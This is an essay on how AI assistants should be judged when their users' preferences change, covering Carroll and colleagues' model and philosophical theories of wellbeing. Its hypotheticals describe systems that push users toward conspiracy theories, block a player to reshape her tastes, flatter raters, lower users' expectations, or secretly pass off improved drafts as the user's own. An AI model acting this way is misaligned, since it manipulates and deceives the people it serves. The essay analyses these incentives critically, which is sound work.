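Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that introduced Alice, built a model that keeps the different sets of preferences apart. Engineers usually describe a decision problem by its situations, the available actions, a rule for what follows from each action, and one reward function. The new model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

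$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible external situations, such as the state of Nadia's drafts. $\Theta$ is the set of her possible states of mind, and $\theta$ is one of them. $A$ is the set of actions open to the system. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action. Because $\theta$ appears in this rule, an action can change the person as well as her surroundings.

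The last part, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, is the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to a single step. She can also score steps she would live through in a different state of mind. For example, the model can represent how someone who has never been a gambler currently rates a future in which she gambles happily.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to all $H$ steps under $\pi$, averaged over everything that might happen. The policy is optimal for that $\theta$ if no alternative $\pi'$ scores higher:

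$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi')\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'$$

The problem is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every reachable $\theta$, meaning every state of mind that some policy could bring about.

A designer who faces an ambiguous problem has to add a rule for scoring whole histories. Carroll and colleagues write this rule as $U(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the full sequence of situations, states of mind and actions. Initial, real-time and final preferences each give a different $U$. Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid the choice by treating the user's state of mind as one more feature of the situation, because this either adopts real-time preferences without an argument or leaves open which $\theta$ to use for scoring.

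### Bob and Alice

In the paper's main example, an AI system can at each step show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary outlook. Ordinary Bob rates a step of exposure at −100, and conspiracist Bob rates it at +100. Ordinary Bob would also give a rating of −100 for a future in which he had come to believe the theories.

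Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracies three times, and each step is scored by how he rates it at the time. He is still his ordinary self at the first exposure, which scores −100. The other two score +100 each, so the total for influencing him is +100. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, the person's original self rates each step of inaction at 10. With the same ratings, leaving Bob alone for three steps scores 30.

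| Whose preferences count | Three exposures | Three steps of inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 30 |
| Real-time | 100 | 30 |
| Final | 300 | 30 |

Under real-time preferences, influencing Bob scores $100(H-2)$ over $H$ steps and inaction scores $10H$, so the system gains by converting him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Under final preferences, planning one step ahead is enough, because Bob is a conspiracist by the end of that step.

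A defender of real-time preferences might accept this result and say that Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his initial dismay, or might say that the numbers are wrong because Bob's objection should be proportional to the years of conspiracy theories he dreads. Carroll and colleagues reply that if ordinary Bob may raise his number to block the change, conspiracist Bob may raise his to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop. They also note that adding the numbers assumes a point from one Bob equals a point from the other, which philosophers and economists have long disputed.

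Most readers will side with ordinary Bob, because conspiracy theories are false and nobody asked for them. The case of Alice, the user who asked her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food, is harder. By her initial preferences, the assistant should refuse the burger, which follows her instruction but overrides an adult who is asking for lunch. By her final preferences, the assistant that soothed her out of her worries has served her well, and she would say so. Initial preferences look better here mainly because she foresaw a moment of weakness and planned for it. But if she had since decided, after careful thought, that eating for pleasure was worth some risk to her health, judging by her initial preferences would hold her to a plan she had good reason to drop.

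### Initial preferences can lock people in

Judging a system only by a person's initial preferences can reward it for keeping that person from changing, because a later change of heart can lower the score but never raise it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a client's preferences at the outset and then train the chatbot to satisfy them. If the client starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later. Similarly, if Bob starts as a conspiracist and then drifts back to his ordinary outlook, the best policy by his initial preferences is to convert him back to conspiracism, over his objections. Learning a person's preferences again every few months might not help, because someone whom the system has kept in one outlook may ask to stay there.

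The paper also has a thought experiment based on *Overcooked*, a game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The person also gets up to one point of enjoyment for each delivery, depending on how much she likes that kind of job, and she comes to like whichever job she does. Suppose she starts out caring only about plates, but will care about both jobs equally once she puts a single onion in a pot. She may then want to spend more of the game on onions. That would be a loss by her initial preferences, so the robot gains by blocking her way to the pot to keep her from acquiring a taste for onions, even when the onion would have raised the team's score.

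A system can also satisfy someone's initial preferences by changing them. The paper adapts Parfit's example of a man whose ambition to be a poet would lead him into a life he came to dislike. Every step of that life scores well when judged by his original ambition, however miserable he is.

### Real-time and final preferences reward making people easy to please

When the robot in the kitchen is judged by real-time preferences, it does the reverse. It changes what the player likes by blocking the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. It does this because someone who loves onions enjoys three deliveries per soup, for a total of 28 points, while someone who loves plates enjoys one, for 26.

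Carroll and colleagues consider people who have two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first once they have left it. They prove that if the best average score per step is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always gain by making the change. The system loses only a finite amount of score in winning someone over, and the benefit continues for as long as it runs. The theorem does not cover people who can change back, as Bob can, but his example follows the same pattern.

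Shortening the planning horizon removes some kinds of influence, since a system cannot be rewarded in training for a plan it has no time to carry out. It can also keep the system from accounting for the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes readers distrust the feed later, so a system that plans one step ahead will serve it and one that plans further ahead may not. The paper mentions that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. In another constructed example, influence is advantageous only for a system that plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. A designer therefore can't pick a safe horizon without knowing how quickly the benefits and harms of each kind of influence arrive.

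There is a better reason to use final preferences, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But training a system to satisfy them gives no weight to what the person thought before the system acted, so any change that ends in approval counts as a success. According to Carroll and colleagues, the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings works roughly this way. Raters compare answers after reading them, so an answer can win by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving something out. Carroll and colleagues match recommenders trained over long horizons with real-time preferences, because a click records what the user wants at that moment. These matches rest on simplifications, and a commercial system may combine several targets, but they suggest that many designers have already chosen a time at which to judge preferences without realizing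 it.

### Requiring every outlook to agree

If any single moment can mislead, a designer could require all of them to approve. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable state of mind rates it at least as high as inaction:

$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This policy always passes the test, so the designer needs a way to choose a better one when it exists. The paper's objective, ParetoUD, picks a passing policy such that no other passing policy is better according to one outlook and at least as good according to all the others.

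This is the most attractive of the paper's proposals. It lets the system influence the user, as a tutor or therapist must, and it guarantees that no version of the user is worse off in expectation, judged by her own preferences, than if the system had done nothing. But a policy is ruled out if even one version of the user would prefer inaction. In four of the five small examples for which the paper tabulates the best policies, only inaction or its nearest equivalent, the default feed, passes.

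The fifth example shows a different weakness. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. The system can frighten him about dehydration until his target is three and he drinks two. He would prefer this to inaction under every outlook he could reach, so the policy passes, although he ends up anxious and still short of his target. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

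Altogether they compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Preferences that score the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Can lock people in, or leave them miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Cannot aim for better preferences than the person would have developed alone, and can still reward influence |
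| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | Those the person has at each step, with no planning ahead | Makes systems less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to justify the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

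Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. They suspect that no definitive notion of the best policy exists once preferences can change. Designers would then have to choose between adding value only where nobody could object, which favours inaction, and deciding for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They still think an assistant might manage acceptably, since people mostly do when they help friends and children through changing preferences, even without a theory of how to do it.

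A single toy example is enough to show that one of the eight objectives isn't safe everywhere. The handful of examples doesn't show how often failures would occur, and the judgements about which outcomes are bad are the authors' own. A ninth objective wouldn't settle every case either, because the same numbers can describe both harmful and welcome influence. In an example with the same numbers as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but energised Diana wishes that the trainer had nudged her. No single formula can favour the preferences of both ordinary Bob and energised Diana. Designers of narrow products can choose a different rule for each case, but a general assistant may have to handle both.

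### Nadia's scores

In Nadia's case, plain help is best by her initial preferences. If her wants change halfway through the year, judging by real-time preferences means using her initial preferences for the first half and her later ones for the second. Ghostwriting then scores 7, the average of 5 and 9, and coaching scores 6.5, the average of 4 and 9.

| Standard | Ghostwriting | Coaching | Plain help | Result |
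|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 | 4 | 6 | Plain help |
| Real-time | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | Ghostwriting |
| Final | 9 | 9 | 6 | Ghostwriting and coaching tie |
| No outlook worse off than under plain help | Fails | Fails | Passes | Plain help |

The real-time result depends heavily on when her wants change. If she holds her later outlook for a fraction $w$ of the year, ghostwriting scores $5+4w$ and coaching $4+5w$. Ghostwriting overtakes plain help once $w$ is above a quarter, and coaching does once $w$ is above two fifths. An assistant that changed her within a month would score about 8.7 for ghostwriting and 8.6 for coaching. Judging by real-time preferences therefore has the undesirable effect of giving the assistant a higher score the faster it changes her.

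Nadia's final preferences give no reason to choose between ghostwriting and coaching, even though her ability to write alone ends at 2 with ghostwriting and 7 with coaching.

The last row treats plain help as equivalent to inaction because it leaves Nadia's wants unchanged. Ghostwriting fails because Nadia initially rates it below plain help, and would rate it lower still after coaching. Coaching fails because it scores 4 against plain help's 6 in her initial outlook, and 2 against 5 in the outlook that ghostwriting would give her. The second veto is odd because it comes from a Nadia who will exist only if the assistant ghostwrites for a year, yet she helps decide whether it should coach. If the designer dropped ghostwriting from the product, she could no longer come to have that outlook, and its veto would disappear. Coaching would then need to satisfy only Nadia's initial outlook, which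 gentler criticism and fewer evening exercises might achieve. The unanimity test can therefore help improve a product even when it rejects the first draft.

The remaining four objectives add little in this case. Her wants would not have changed on their own, so her natural-shifts preferences are the same as her initial ones. The constrained real-time objective rules out both policies that change her. If we assume that she rates each short period as she rates the year, a myopic assistant would start with plain help and continue with it, because her wants would stay the same. A privileged set of preferences selects the policy rated highest in whichever row the designer prefers.

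### Whether preferences track welfare

The argument so far depends on the assumption that preferences show what is good for a person at the time she holds them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) deny that recommender research has justified this assumption. Researchers commonly say that their systems estimate what users prefer and then recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a moral justification as well as a technical description, because it ranks outcomes by users' welfare and measures welfare by how well preferences are satisfied. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and so no explicit theory of which preferences bear on welfare. In their view, the field relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

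Someone who opens a video about a celebrity's divorce at one in the morning may prefer it to the other five videos on the screen without preferring it to sleep. She may be watching so that she can talk to her sister about it. Or she may have clicked out of habit, with no real preference. The log is the same in each case, so a designer needs a theory of which preferences matter before he can say what the click shows about her welfare.

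*What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises an earlier article in which Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani argued that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. A person's choices are at least evidence of what she wants, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. But Li describes several ways in which this evidence can mislead. People often act against their stated preferences. Their surroundings may constrain them, or they may be giving up one value for another. They may also choose inconsistently when they are uncertain. Li cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

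A defender can answer by supplying the missing theory. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) attempts this for systems that suggest places to go. It accepts that revealed preferences are an imperfect guide, partly because two people who visit the same places may weigh the journey against the enjoyment differently. So it explicitly defines a traveller's welfare as net utility, and proposes that a recommender should make no suggestion, or a safer one, when it is uncertain whether a trip would leave her better off. This answers much of Khosrowi and Beck's complaint within one narrow domain, but leaves open which time's preferences should count. If a year of recommendations changes how much she enjoys galleries, the net utility of the same trip depends on whether it is judged by her old tastes or her new ones.

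### The wider critique of preference-based alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader case against preferentism. They challenge the idea that a system should satisfy its user's preferences, along with three other assumptions: that people act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences; that a rational agent maximises expected utility; and that aligning a system with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

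There is some evidence that alignment researchers do work from the view being criticized. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their review builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique, so it isn't an independent check on whether preferentism is the right diagnosis, but the lack of definitions is significant even without that diagnosis.

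Part of the critique concerns measurement. The formula for choice given earlier treats people's errors as noise, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that the errors follow patterns. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and respond to how a question is worded. A system might try to learn a user's biases along with her preferences. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a system cannot tell from choices alone whether a person pursues her preferences imperfectly or systematically works against them, even if it favours simpler explanations. A defender can reply that nobody takes the second possibility seriously, and that a designer may add reasonable assumptions about how people think, for example that they make sensible use of limited time and attention. The critics themselves recommend models of this kind. Such models make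 preferences harder to learn from behaviour alone, but that difficulty doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may not fit on one scale. A defender can adapt here too, by using ranges or several scales side by side. But if Nadia can say only that a year of coaching would be worth between 3 and 7 to her, the designer can no longer tell from her initial preferences whether plain help, at 6, is better.

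A harder objection to answer is that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Defenders see this as the standard's great merit, because it keeps the designer's opinions out. That defence works well when users had their preferences before they used the assistant. But when the assistant has produced the preference, neutrality between the Nadia who wants finished pieces and the Nadia who wants to write them lets the company produce whichever is cheaper to serve.

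Mathematically, a single ranking of whole lives, including the changes within them, could lie behind Nadia's three outlooks. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a rule $U$ for scoring histories, an engineer can rewrite the problem with one fixed reward function by including the entire history in the description of the situation. But the proof assumes $U$, so it can't help anyone choose it. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a designer could discover such a ranking, if people have one, because the designer would need a correct model of every bias or a user who could answer from an ideally informed and impartial state of mind.

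The critics propose instead that an assistant follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A defender may suspect that this still relies on preferences, since people negotiate for what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing a judgement about what a norm requires from an overall preference. A football fan can judge that the referee should award a penalty against her team and still hope that he doesn't.

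They still accept that a system can learn a reward function from people's preferences when the task is narrow and people are willing to trade their values off against one another in it. A route planner that learns how many extra minutes a driver will travel to avoid a toll is probably such a case, and it is likely to have little effect on what she wants from life.

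## Judging by informed preferences, felt experience or a list of goods

The designer hasn't been able to settle which policy is best for Nadia by consulting her preferences at one moment or another. Under other theories of wellbeing, he can ask what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well, how her life feels to her, or how much it contains of certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship.

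### The ideal adviser

People want some things only because they are mistaken. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Informed preferences are attractive mainly because they correct such mistakes by the person's own standards. A designer who sets aside a misinformed request appeals to the user's values rather than replacing them with his own.

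The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arrives at the informed-preference standard through cases in which simpler standards fail. One case, from Parfit, involves a drug that resembles a badly designed app. It gives no pleasure, but it is free, always available and so addictive that anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a strong desire for more. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, everyone has a reason to start taking it. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this result, since few people want to be addicts. But that approach fails for an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life is like. His preference concerns his whole life, but we can learn little from it about what would be good for him.

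To be fully informed, the monk would need the facts about every life open to him, the ability to understand them, experience of what each life is like, and the skill to reason from his aims to the means. Shemmer (2011) adds these requirements one at a time in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. Once the monk met them all, he might be a very different person. Shemmer illustrates the difficulty with an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire to work on hard problems has little to do with what makes a good life for the labourer.

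Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gets round this by making the informed self an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, reproduces the key passage. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about his constitution, capacities, circumstances and history. He calls the result A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual position:

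$$x\text{ is good for }A\iff A^{+}\text{ would want }A\text{ to want }x$$

The question is now what A+ wants for his less informed self, rather than what he wants for himself. Someone who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopaedia, but he could still want his ignorant self to read one. The "conditional fallacy" is the mistake of overlooking how the imagined improvement changes what the person needs.

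Railton's adviser doesn't tell everyone to live the same way, because Railton ties a person's reasons for acting to that person's own ends and expects that no one kind of life will suit everybody. An example that John Rawls made famous shows the drawback of this tolerance. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. Others take the example to show that informed preferences are not enough.

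An AI system might approximate the adviser by calculation. In the discussion beneath *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, with someone about to drink a glass of bleach that she believes is water. The system first builds a model of her choices, which predicts that she will drink the bleach. It then separates what she ultimately values from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again, which now predicts that she would choose water. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting coherent advice from it isn't simple. The method also assumes that her values stay fixed while her beliefs change, which is more plausible in the bleach case than over a year of coaching.

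A deeper puzzle for anyone who bases a person's good on her wants is why those wants should be corrected at all. In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's critique by the writer Gwern, one commenter quotes the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch. We have a reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, even with a dying battery. Likewise, if wanting something is what makes it good for Nadia, her uninformed wants seem as authoritative as any others. *On the limits of idealized values* offers a partial answer: people do think they can make mistakes about what to value, as Alfred would. But the natural explanation of such mistakes is that something can be good or bad for a person whether or not she wants it, which a preference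 theorist can't accept.

### A judge who changes with each life

The philosopher David Sobel, in the 1994 article that Gwern outlines, and Connie Rosati, in 1995, questioned whether anyone could do the adviser's job. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains one of her arguments with ice cream. A person can try liquorice and then peach without their tastes changing. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because each life develops or stifles the sensibilities needed to appreciate the other. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

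Sobel considers three ways an adviser could become informed about the lives she compares, and sees a problem with each. If she doesn't live them, she may lack information that only experience can supply. If she lives them one after another, her memory of the first affects how she experiences the second. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she gives a series of separate verdicts that someone still has to combine.

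Nadia's case has this structure. Suppose her initial self, her self after ghostwriting and her self after coaching all read the same complete and accurate account of the three possible years. Each could still put a different year first, because new information doesn't explain how her wants changed. Initial Nadia might raise her score of 4 for coaching when she learns how much she would come to love it. Or she might take this as a warning, as people do when they hear how much they would enjoy gambling once hooked.

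An adviser who lived through a year of ghostwriting and then a year of coaching would judge them by a coached writer's tastes. If the order were reversed, she might well judge them by the tastes ghostwriting gave her. If she forgot each year before the next began, she would rate ghostwriting 9, coaching 9 and plain help 6, but she would have no way to compare the two 9s.

Yudkowsky suggests that the different versions of a person could be reconciled by a parliament, an idea he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Nadia's case, the result would depend on the voting rule. If her three selves add up their ratings, all the policies tie at 15 points. If they compare the policies in pairs, plain help beats ghostwriting and coaching, each by two votes to one. A commenter on the same page asks why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when nobody accepts it as the final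 answer to disagreements between people.

The critics haven't shown that the approach is hopeless. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the adviser leads to vexing problems. He also points out that her arguments don't apply to accounts that require only all the information a person can take in, rather than all the information there is. Gwern rejects Sobel's premise that the adviser must never err, because no system of ethics could meet that requirement. Both replies are good, and a designer doesn't need a perfect adviser. But they don't help much with Nadia, because her selves can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Another participant in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism* suggests that when informed selves recommend different lives, neither life may be better than the other. That view is respectable, but the designer still has to choose which product to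 release.

An informed-preference standard might exclude some informed verdicts. Yudkowsky remarks that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to treat that foreseeable enthusiasm as a reason to give him any. He would judge future experiences by his current values, including his current views about acquiring new desires. This handles the heroin case, but it also makes initial preferences the standard again, though in a better-informed form, and risks holding people to values they would have had good reason to outgrow.

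Even a single adviser with settled tastes needs the right attitude to the person she advises. Rosati argues that someone may not care about what her informed self cares about. For example, a woman who freely tells her friends their faults may lack the empathy to grasp how this hurts them. Her informed self, as adviser, must have that empathy, but the woman may be no more moved by this adviser's wishes than a person who hates chocolate would be by those of an imaginary self who craved it. Shemmer reads Rosati as wavering about this argument, because the informed standpoint may still address the concerns that led someone to seek advice.

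Shemmer worries that Railton's theory depends on the goodwill of the adviser, A+. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would suspect A+ of cruelty before we concluded that hard work was good for A. Stipulating that A+ is benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting to promote someone's wellbeing, which is what the theory is meant to define. Shemmer looks for a weaker requirement, that A+ could justify the advice to somebody whom A has good reason to trust. He argues that the best version of Railton's theory, repaired this way, no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by wellbeing.

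A designer can still use informed preferences to find mistakes of fact. Before Nadia chooses a policy, the assistant can show her how much practice each would give her and what writers who lived through such a year now say about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to inform her before acting. On an informed-desire theory, a person benefits only when she gets something she actually desires. If Nadia would want coaching only after learning more about it, coaching her before she has learned this satisfies no desire she has.

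### Pleasure and satisfaction

A hedonist doesn't have to choose between Nadia's selves. A pleasant hour is pleasant for the person living it, whatever she thought of the prospect a year before. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave hedonism its simplest modern form, measured pleasures and pains by how long they last and how intense they are. We can write a life's total as

$$W=\sum_i d_i\,p_i$$

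where $d_i$ is the duration of each experience and $p_i$ its intensity, positive for pleasure and negative for pain. The formula needs no decision about whose outlook should count, because each feeling counts as it is felt. It also captures a common conviction that nothing can benefit a person unless she enjoys it.

Judging a life by its total pleasure has some odd consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only very faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life averaged 50 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's 0.1, the oyster's total would be higher after 40,000 years. Many people would still choose to be human. John Stuart Mill tried to explain why by distinguishing higher from lower pleasures, which judges who had experienced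 both would identify. His critics answer that if reading Shakespeare is a better pleasure because it is nobler, something besides pleasantness makes it better. Sobel's problem also applies to Mill's judges whenever experiencing a pleasure changes the taste they judge it by.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you whatever experiences you thought most valuable or enjoyable for the rest of your life. You might seem to write a great novel, and you would never know you were on the machine. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have those experiences. If he is right, wellbeing involves more than how life feels.

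Ghostwriting differs from the experience machine because Nadia knows who wrote her pieces. An assistant would come closer to the machine if it secretly improved her drafts overnight and let her believe that the improvements were hers. She might then enjoy her apparent progress as much as a writer whose talent was really growing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of Nozick's experience machine. A hedonist can admit that most people recoil from the machine and explain why in terms of pleasure. People who aim directly at their own pleasure can't lose themselves in a book or a game, so they enjoy these things less. Those who value reading and playing for their own sake will probably enjoy life more, and they would naturally recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true. This explains the reaction without showing that it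 is mistaken. The hedonist must still accept that the deception leaves Nadia no worse off if it never comes to light and doesn't reduce her pleasure.

Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of how well her life is going. It differs from the sum of her pleasures, since she can be satisfied with a year of exhausting work that she enjoyed very little. Psychologists who study happiness commonly measure it by asking people, and the philosopher L. W. Sumner has built a theory of wellbeing on it. Its appeal is that each person decides which parts of her life matter and how much. But she judges her life against what she expects and cares about, so a system that changes either one also changes the standard she judges by.

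People who have been badly off for a long time may come to expect very little. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations than others". Gabriel uses the passage to question preferences, but it applies to contentment as well. A crude model shows why. Suppose satisfaction is the gap between what a person has and what she expects:

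$$S=\text{what she has}-\text{what she expects}$$

If Nadia's writing is at 5 and she expects 7, she scores −2. An assistant could raise her score to +1 by helping her writing reach 8 or by talking her expectations down to 4, but in the second case her writing wouldn't have improved. An assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health instead of helping her eat better would be taking the same shortcut.

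A hedonist, who judges wellbeing by felt experience, can reply that the relief is real. For a person with an incurable illness, learning to be content with less may be the best thing available, and it would be cruel to say she has gained nothing. The hedonist can also object to lowering expectations when a better life would have brought more pleasure. But when the feelings are equal, he has no reason to prefer the better writing, and the assistant may find it easier to change how a user feels than to change the user's life.

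Nadia's ratings record her preferences, and the case doesn't include how she feels. If we assume that at each moment she feels as content as she rates the year she is having, the scores match the earlier ones for real-time preferences, with ghostwriting first at 7. But if daily praise raised her contentment under plain help to 8, plain help would win, even though the praise had taught her nothing. Judging by feeling removes the argument over whose preferences count, but it leaves the incentive to make Nadia easy to please.

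### Lists of goods

A list of goods blocks this shortcut if it includes things that praise can't supply. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin, 2025) defends a list of six: friendship and other affective relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health. The argument for such lists starts from what people want for those they love. When asked what they want for their children, people name things like health and friendship without first checking whether the children want them. Such a list also appeals to designers because it stays the same after the assistant has changed someone's mind.

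Reichlin proposes a test to answer critics who complain that such lists are arbitrary. A good belongs on the list if most people want it most of the time, if most who get it welcome it even when they hadn't wanted it, and if the satisfaction lasts. People who have it without noticing must also be able to come to appreciate it, and those who lose it must miss it deeply. Revenge fails the test because its satisfaction soon fades, even though many people want it. Health passes easily because people who hardly notice it while they are well feel its loss at once.

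On Reichlin's account, people's desires and satisfactions are evidence that something is good but don't make it good, so the list of goods doesn't change when one user's desires do. But if a system with a very large number of users changed what most people want and miss, it would alter the evidence that Reichlin's test relies on. The list might still be right, but it would be harder to check by asking people who had all used the system.

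Researchers who measure wellbeing have their own lists. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They draw on the work of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and give his domains of flourishing as physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. Reichlin's list also includes health and relationships, but it leaves out virtue because he thinks that being good too often fails to make people better off. Because VanderWeele includes life satisfaction, an assistant that lowered Nadia's expectations could still improve her score in that domain, though not in the others.

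The harder problem is how to weigh the items. Suppose a designer takes only two goods from Reichlin's list. He measures achievement by Nadia's ability to write alone, which is 2 under ghostwriting, 7 under coaching and 4 under plain help. He measures friendship by the evenings she has free to see people, and for the sake of the example these score 8, 3 and 7. If achievement has weight $\alpha$ and friendship has weight $1-\alpha$, the totals are

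$$\text{ghostwriting}=8-6\alpha,\qquad \text{coaching}=3+4\alpha,\qquad \text{plain help}=7-3\alpha$$

Ghostwriting ranks first if $\alpha$ is below 1/3, plain help if it is between 1/3 and 4/7, and coaching if it is above 4/7. Two designers who accept the same list and the same measurements could therefore build different assistants if they choose different values of $\alpha$.

Reichlin doesn't think the goods have a fixed order. He lets people prioritize them differently and accepts that some goods may hardly feature in a good life. This is sensible, since a hermit and a politician needn't have the same balance of friendship and achievement. But if Nadia sets the priorities, the assistant can influence the result by changing them. After the assistant has ghostwritten for her for a year, she may well say that her own skill matters less than her free evenings.

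### Goods that leave a person cold

Coaching would add to Nadia's skill, but after ghostwriting she would rate a year of coaching at 2. If we tell her that the year would be good for her anyway, we face the charge of alienation. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind this charge, which is that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. A list theorist can accept that something may benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Many people find this hard to believe, particularly if the person remains indifferent all her life.

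Reichlin replies that most reasonable people will come to value the goods on his list once they have experienced them, though he admits that a few will never value some of them. A shy person may have no wish for friends, then let a relative talk him into meeting people and find that his life is better for it. Someone who lacks the confidence to make decisions may need patient support before she values her autonomy.

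This is a plausible answer for friendship. It is weaker when a system can produce the approval, since Nadia also comes to like ghostwriting and ends up rating it 9. Reichlin can reply that his test depends on more than whether people come to like something, and that it draws on the experience of people in general. He would need those other parts of the test here, because both a good teacher and a manipulative assistant can win later approval.

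Hybrid theories, which Parfit discussed, respond to alienation by holding that worthwhile things such as knowledge or friendship benefit a person only if they also bring her pleasure or satisfy her desires. Philosophers call the underlying idea the resonance constraint, which holds that whatever makes someone better off must be something she favours, or would favour if she met conditions such as being rational or informed.

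Richard Arneson imagined a woman, Samantha, who loves someone and is loved in return but has no positive attitude towards the relationship. On a hybrid view, the love does not benefit her. Reichlin doubts that the case is possible, because a person who in no way endorses a loving relationship can't really be said to love. If he is right, friendship and love by their nature partly satisfy the hybrid view's requirement of a positive attitude. Skill does not guarantee such an attitude, because people can become very good at things they dislike.

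A simple way to score a hybrid is to take the lower of two numbers, one for worth and one for welcome, so that neither can make up for a lack of the other. This assumes that the two scales are comparable, which the theories don't establish. The scores below use Nadia's ability to write on her own as the measure of worth and her rating of the year as the measure of welcome.

| Whose welcome counts | Ghostwriting | Coaching | Plain help |
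|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Nadia | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nadia after ghostwriting | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nadia after coaching | 1 | 7 | 4 |

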